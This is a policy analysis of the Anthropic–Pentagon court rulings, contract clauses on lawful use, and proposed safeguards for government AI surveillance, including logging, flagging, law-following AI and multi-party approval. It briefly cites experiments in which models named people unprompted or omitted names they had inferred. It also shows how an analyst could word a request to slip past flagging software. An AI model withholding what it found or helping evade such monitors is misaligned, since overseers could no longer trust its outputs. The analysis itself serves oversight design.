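On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That designation rested on a 2018 law about the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use.

Anthropic argued that the law required bad intent, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, disagreed. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, whether the law applies depends on what Anthropic does, regardless of its motives.

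The majority found "ample support" for the department's decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation had also left the department unsure whether the model would work when needed. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

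The majority's concern about reliability has some basis, because a model that nobody can alter remotely may still refuse a request during an operation. But the evidence before Lin gives little reason to think that the two disputed bans would cause such refusals. The refusals at the CDC came from the commercial version, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its usage policy on Pentagon systems. Amodei had also told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about.

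Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). She argued in her dissent that Congress wrote the 2018 law to deal with "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts through deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor "willing and able" to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable counts as a certain source of manipulation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed the other way.

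If Henderson is right about the consequences, the ruling discourages suppliers from enforcing their limits. The department has more reason to exclude a company that can detect and block a forbidden use than one that only prohibits it in writing.

### Why both rulings can stand

The courts reviewed separate designations under laws with different definitions. Section 3252 applies to an "adversary," which might not include an American company that openly refuses a contract term. The 2018 law applies to "any person," which does include such a company. Congress also gave the D.C. Circuit sole power to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin could not strike down the designation made under it. The D.C. Circuit does not hear appeals from California.

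The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. Lin's judgment protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its other business with those contractors.

The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. The courts considered much the same events, but one found punishment for speech and the other found a dispute over a contract term. A higher court may have to settle the question. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked for that appeal to wait until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

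On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending then, and the two sides had not settled.

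### OpenAI's contract and the civilian clause

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It published part of the contract, which allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. The contract listed laws and policies that already applied, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333. It also ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, but tied that limit to the same laws. Such a contract adds little protection against mission creep, because a government lawyer who reinterprets the law also changes what the contract allows.

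After criticism, OpenAI and the department revised the wording within days. The new version bars intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses bought personal data. OpenAI also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without another contract change.

The ban on using purchased data is an improvement, since agencies argue that they can lawfully buy such data without a warrant. But the word "intentional" leaves a gap, because officials can say they did not intend to watch an American whose messages they collected incidentally. The public also can't tell whether the March wording covers OpenAI's later work on classified networks, because the department has not published the agreement it announced in May.

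OpenAI said it would keep more control over hosting than Anthropic had. It would run its models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. In principle, this could let it notice and block a forbidden use. Amodei dismissed the arrangements as "safety theater" in an internal memo that Lin's judgment quotes. His remark is weak evidence because he runs a competitor and wrote the memo on the day of the ban, but outsiders can't test OpenAI's claim either.

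In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, proposed a similar clause for civilian contracts. The clause would have licensed agencies to use AI systems for "any lawful government purpose" and prohibited the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's own policies. It would therefore have applied to refusals trained into a model as well as to restrictions in a contract. After suppliers objected, GSA extended the comment period and left the clause out of that spring's update to its standard contracts.

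A clause of this kind could affect Americans more directly than the Pentagon's does, because civilian agencies such as ICE and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security investigate people inside the United States every day.

### The case for and against private limits

The main argument against private limits is that elected governments should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. AFPI, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It says that a company may decline the military's business but should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, concluding that "the President and the Secretary of War" must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

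The argument is strongest when a decision is urgent. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. If his account is accurate, a commander might have had to wait for a company's permission during an attack. Voters can't remove a chief executive whose judgement they distrust, and another company might use the same power to obstruct a government whose politics it disliked.

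A supplier that refuses work has little veto power while its rivals are willing to do it. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. The objection to suppliers having a veto would be stronger if every leading developer imposed the same limit, because a few companies would then be setting military policy in practice.

The appeal to democracy also assumes that elected representatives have considered the use in question. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the executive branch's lawyers usually decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret. The government and the FISA Court treated bulk collection of phone records as lawful for years before an appeals court disagreed. A supplier bound by such a clause would have had little basis for objecting during those years.

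Even when read correctly, the law can permit uses of AI that many people would call mass surveillance. For example, an agency could use a language model to combine incidentally collected messages and purchased location data into profiles of millions of people. An AI company can ban such uses before Congress or the courts deal with them.

"Mass surveillance" has no settled legal meaning, and Anthropic's policy also allowed foreign intelligence analysis, so it is unclear whether summarising the Section 702 database, which contains many Americans' messages, would have broken the company's ban on mass surveillance. Many of the FBI's improper searches were for one person at a time, so such a ban probably would not have covered them.

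Private limits also depend on a company's willingness to lose business. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. It estimated that the government's measures, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and a weaker company might have given in. In June Michael said the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to Anthropic's competitors, according to MeriTalk. The military also found a replacement when Google left Project Maven in 2018.

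Anthropic's refusal did not prevent the Pentagon from obtaining a model for the uses the company had ruled out. But it made the demand for "all lawful uses" a public issue, and OpenAI tightened its own terms within days. A company's refusal may be most useful as a warning to legislators about a possible use they have not yet debated.

Neither company's contractual limits on surveillance protect foreigners outside the United States, who already have little protection from surveillance under American law. A supplier can defend this gap on the grounds that foreign intelligence is these agencies' job, and that refusing to help with it would mean giving up most national security work. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons would do more to protect people abroad, who are the most likely targets of such weapons.

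## Safeguards proposed for AI in government

As Patel argues, existing surveillance rules were written on the assumption that a person does the searching and reading. The limits a company sets on government use of its AI last only as long as its contract. Researchers and legislators have therefore proposed safeguards specifically for AI.

### Complete logs

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records. A complete log would contain each instruction, the searches the model ran, the data it opened and its answer. Agencies may not destroy federal records without approval from the National Archives, so officials would find it harder to delete evidence of improper use.

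Logging addresses expansion that begins when someone types a new instruction and nobody else finds out. The FBI's filter searches went uncounted for ten years because nobody had classed them as queries. A log of every action wouldn't depend on officials deciding in advance which ones to count.

Agencies would have to keep the logs themselves. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to retain no data, so a company may have no second copy. An inspector general could check the log for gaps by comparing it with the amount of computing the agency used. A log that copied every message a model read would preserve Americans' messages after the agency was required to delete them, so logs should identify messages without reproducing them.

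*S. 4402* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a bill by Senator Adam Schiff, would require the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to report within 120 days every use of AI with access to unminimised FISA data, including its purpose and testing, and to publish an unclassified version of the report. Before giving a new AI system such access, they would have to notify congressional committees and the FISA Court's presiding judge, and assess whether the use was legal.

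Under the bill, the judge would receive a notice but gain no new power to refuse. The notice requirement applies only to new systems, not to new uses of a system that already has access, which is a serious gap for general-purpose models. The bill also does not cover data collected under Executive Order 12333.

### Automatic flagging

No staff could read complete logs of a large agency's AI use. Forethought suggests that software flag suspicious activity and send it to an oversight body, ideally something like the FISA Court or a congressional committee. It argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can check. Flagging could reveal practices that staff never report because they regard them as routine, such as the FBI's exigent letters.

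False alarms would limit how widely flagging could be used. If each of the 1.7 million users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform made ten requests a day, and the software wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 1,700 false alarms a day, far too many for a court with 11 part-time judges. Flagging is more practical for the smaller number of staff who can search raw intelligence, especially if lawyers with security clearances review the flags first.

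The FISA Court could order an agency to stop or to delete data. A congressional committee could hold hearings, but members of the president's party might not want to. Who defines "suspicious" matters as much as who receives the software's reports. If an agency's lawyers have secretly decided that a new use is legal, they are unlikely to have the software set to flag it, so the court should approve the criteria. To catch misuse that the software doesn't flag, Forethought also wants intelligence whistleblowers to be free to speak to Congress and GAO to have more capacity to audit AI in national security.

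### Rules based on what a model reveals

An inference-based rule would apply when a model's answer singled out an American or revealed something about that person, such as their politics, whereas the current rules on U.S.-person queries depend on what the analyst typed. The system could withhold that part of the answer until the analyst gave a reason and obtained any approval the law required. The rule is meant to limit mission creep in which the data and the law stay the same but a new tool extracts more from the data, as happened with Swedish phone metadata.

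The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would be a partial safeguard. It still defines a query as the use of "1 or more terms" to retrieve information, but the definition includes automated searches. It also includes searches within the results of an earlier search, which would cover the FBI's filter.

The bill's main protection covers any query that uses a term associated with an American or a person in the United States, or any query with a significant purpose of retrieving information about such people. A question about who is organising a protest could therefore be covered even if it named nobody. Officials would need a warrant or a FISA order covering the person to read the messages that a covered query returned. The bill makes exceptions for consent, defensive cybersecurity and emergencies involving a threat of death or serious injury.

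Agencies would have to record the terms, date, user and justification of every query. They would have to attribute any query run by software to the official who caused it, so that an analyst could not blame the software.

The word "terms" leaves some doubt about whether having a model read every message and report a pattern counts as a query. Government lawyers could argue that the model retrieved nothing by using a term. A court might reply that the analyst's instruction consists of terms. Congress could avoid the dispute by defining a query as any use of a system to find information about a person.

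The same bill would narrow the exceptions to the five-year limit on keeping Americans' information, leaving mostly material needed in legal proceedings. An agency could no longer use a model to write thousands of justifications for keeping unreviewed messages. But it could still use a model to label more of those messages as foreign intelligence, which the limit does not cover.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) comes closer to an inference-based rule. It would bar the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, from using AI on information about an American in the United States for purposes that include identifying the person across datasets, mapping their associations, giving them a risk score and building a dossier on them. It makes exceptions for consent, cybersecurity, and specific, credible threats to the department's people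 or property.

Gillibrand's bill still depends on the user's purpose, so it might not cover a model that names someone without being asked, as agents sometimes did in the experiments by Ko's team. The bill also bans using AI "solely" on the basis of protected speech, and the word "solely" creates the same loophole as in the 2024 White House framework.

A rule based purely on results would apply too often, because translating a foreigner's email often reveals something about an American. Analysts who had to justify every sentence that did so would soon approve the prompts without thinking. A better trigger might be a model selecting or ranking people, or combining several messages to describe one person. The FISA Court could approve the trigger as part of the yearly search rules, and Justice Department auditors could test it. The auditors would need records of the model's searches as well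 as its answers, because Wen and Li found that models sometimes worked out a name but left it out of their answers.

### AI trained to refuse unlawful instructions

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors have proposed "law-following AI", meaning AI systems trained to obey the law and not just their instructions. Such a system would refuse an unlawful order even from a senior official. The proposal is meant to make up for the loss of human staff who might refuse such orders. Forethought gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

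Congress could require that models the government buys be trained to refuse unlawful orders, with independent testers checking that the training worked. Forethought points out that an executive order already requires the government's AI systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, so a precedent exists for rules about how models behave. Refusing unlawful orders would also be compatible with an "all lawful uses" clause, at least in principle.

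The proposal leaves open which laws a model should follow, how it should judge whether an action would probably break them, and in what settings the duty should apply. The hardest problem is who decides what is lawful:

- If the agency's lawyers decide, the model will carry out any secret reinterpretation they approve. In 2010, a law-following model would probably have helped to search Americans' bulk phone records, since no appeals court ruled against that programme until 2015.
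- If the developer decides, a private company gains the veto over government that critics of Anthropic objected to.
- Courts have the best claim to decide, but they often rule years after an agency starts a practice, and some practices never reach them.

A model could refuse only plainly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a court or an inspector general. Forethought also suggests a narrower minimum, that government AI should not help undermine the constitutional order, but accepts that this would be hard to assess.

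Law-following AI would be most useful against an official who openly breaks the law. It would do little to stop mission creep when officials reinterpret existing law, and nothing when a new law widens their powers. An agency could also retrain a downloadable model to follow illegal orders.

### Approval by more than one party

For the most dangerous uses, the law could require two or more parties to approve, and the software could be designed not to run until they did. Forethought suggests this to make it harder for a leader to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents. The same requirement could apply to searching a whole intelligence database for people of a certain kind. It would prevent one official from starting a new use alone.

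The Pentagon already has such a rule for autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must normally approve a system before formal development. A similar group must approve it before the military uses it. The deputy secretary can waive these steps for an urgent military need, but the 2026 defence act requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days. All of these officials serve under the defence secretary, so the rule works better for catching mistakes than for blocking a decision from the top.

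Dividing control between separate institutions makes collusion harder. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese identity system for AI agents, which China planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The Ministry of Public Security knows people's identities, and the State Information Center knows which pseudonym each agent belongs to. Neither alone can identify the person behind an agent. He, Shan and colleagues accept that a state able to compel both institutions can defeat the design, but argue that doing so leaves a record in two places.

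A FISA Court judge could give the second approval for American surveillance, much as a British judicial commissioner must approve a minister's warrant. An approver outside the courts might not be independent, because the president could probably dismiss them.

### Where the bills stand

Congress has passed none of the 2026 bills described here. Any that do not pass before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

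Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act on 12 March (Office of Senator Mike Lee, *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, 2026). The Senate version (U.S. Senate, 2026) went to the Judiciary Committee, and the House version went to the Judiciary and Intelligence committees. The bill would renew Section 702 until April 2030 and restrict federal law enforcement's purchases from data brokers. It also has a section on searching data collected outside FISA.

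Two rival bills, the SAFE Act and the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, would also renew Section 702 with reforms. EPIC's *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) blamed Republican leaders for refusing floor votes on such reforms. At least one FISA reform bill has got past the committee stage. It is led by Lee, has sponsors ranging from Ted Cruz to Bernie Sanders, and went onto the Senate's calendar on 14 April (BillTrack50, 2026). The Senate can take up a bill on its calendar but doesn't have to.

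Schiff's bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April, and Gillibrand's went to the Armed Services Committee in June.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, which covers nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, is probably the AI limit most likely to become law soon. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) says the Senate committee's version of the yearly defence bill includes the act. Slotkin told NOTUS that its place in the bill's base text meant both parties agreed on it (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*).

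The breadth of the surveillance ban may depend on its wording. Slotkin said in her statement that AI "cannot be used to spy on the American people", while the *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) describes a ban on "domestic mass surveillance". The second wording may not cover a search for a dozen protest organisers, which is spying but not necessarily mass surveillance.

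The Senate's defence bill failed a procedural vote by 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Democrats blocked it over the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). The House has passed its own version, which Cooper and Burke were still comparing with the Senate committee's draft in mid-October (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The AI limits therefore depend on what negotiators put in the final text.

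The 2026 defence act is already law. According to Basumallik and colleagues, its main requirement for assessing AI is that the Pentagon assess its major systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. A surveillance tool used by a small intelligence unit could therefore fall outside the requirement.

### The tyrant test and the cost of delay

In *Surveillance and the Tyrant Test* (2021), Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University, criticizes three common approaches to police technology: trusting the police, banning the technology as beyond reform, and managing it through technical rules and audits. He instead proposes a "tyrant test", which means designing safeguards by assuming that officials will abuse a new power and then working out what limits it needs. His model is the Fourth Amendment, which was motivated by fear of a tyrannical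 government. Some surveillance technology could pass the test, but only if overlapping institutions had real authority over it and individuals had rights they could enforce.

Ferguson was writing about the police, and local communities can't easily supervise a secret intelligence agency. His test is still useful there, applied by imagining that the agency's head is hostile to rights. That person could neglect or falsify logs that only the agency holds, and could appoint lawyers who tell a model designed to follow the law that anything is lawful. Requiring a second approver adds little protection if the same president can dismiss both.

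A requirement for a court order would be more durable, because the agency's head can't dismiss the judge. The Government Surveillance Reform Act would also bar the government from using improperly accessed information in any court or agency proceeding, and it has a section on when surveillance counts as an injury that lets someone sue. These remedies don't depend on the agency's goodwill, but they work only if someone discovers the violation.

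The objection to the tyrant test is that rules designed for the worst official also slow down other officials. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Forethought also takes the concern seriously, arguing that a democracy has to survive foreign competition, and prefers safeguards that reduce capability only slightly. In June an EFF policy analyst told a House subcommittee that governments must adopt strong safeguards at the same time as powerful AI (Richman, 2026, *EFF Testifies to Congress on Protecting Americans’ Rights from Government AI*).

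The proposals differ greatly in how much delay they would cause. Logging adds almost none, and flagging can happen after the user has an answer. Getting a court order could take days, but analysts would need one only to read about particular Americans, not to translate a message from a battlefield. The concern about adoption is therefore a good argument against requiring approval for every use of AI, but a weak one against logs or against requiring approval for the small share of uses that single out Americans.

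### A translation model asked for protest organisers

Suppose the NSA has a licence to use a model for translating messages collected under Section 702. The model can search the database for related messages, which helps it translate slang and code words. An analyst tells it to list the people organising next month's protests against immigration raids. The model searches the messages and returns eight names, six of them Americans living in the United States.

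| Safeguard | What it would record | What it would block | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | The instruction, searches, messages opened and names | Nothing | Nothing, but someone has to look |
| Automatic flagging | A request that does not fit a translation licence | Nothing until an overseer acts | A request worded as translation |
| Schiff's bill | The system's official purpose | Nothing | The new instruction |
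| Government Surveillance Reform Act | The query, the analyst and the justification | Reading the Americans' messages without a court order | An answer that lawyers say involved no search term |
| Gillibrand's bill | The system's approved mission and its activity | Making the list of Americans | The same request at the FBI or ICE |
| Inference-based rule | The six Americans and the analyst's reason | Showing their names before approval | Names the model found but left out |
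| Law-following AI | A refusal, if the system logs it | The request, if the model judges it unlawful | A breach of the licence that breaks no law |
| Multi-party approval | The second party's decision | The search, if each search for people needs approval | The search, if officials approved the system only once |

An auditor would need two of these records to show mission creep. The report required by Schiff's bill would show that officials had described the system as a translator, and the log would show that an analyst had used it to pick out protesters.

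The analyst could try to disguise the request by asking the model to translate a batch of messages and note who was giving instructions. Flagging software might classify that as translation, and so might a law-following model. An inference-based rule would be more likely to catch it, because the answer would still single out the same six people.

If the NSA's director had ordered the search and government lawyers had approved it, overseers would receive a flag with a legal memo attached. An approver inside the agency would probably agree to the search. Gillibrand's bill would still forbid the list, but the director might claim that the protesters threatened a military base. An overseer would then have to decide whether the threat was as specific and credible as the bill requires.

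The agency could also have prevented the original request by giving the model less access. A translator that receives one message at a time and cannot search the database has no way to list a protest's organisers. It would sometimes translate less accurately, because it could not look up how the same people had used a code word before.
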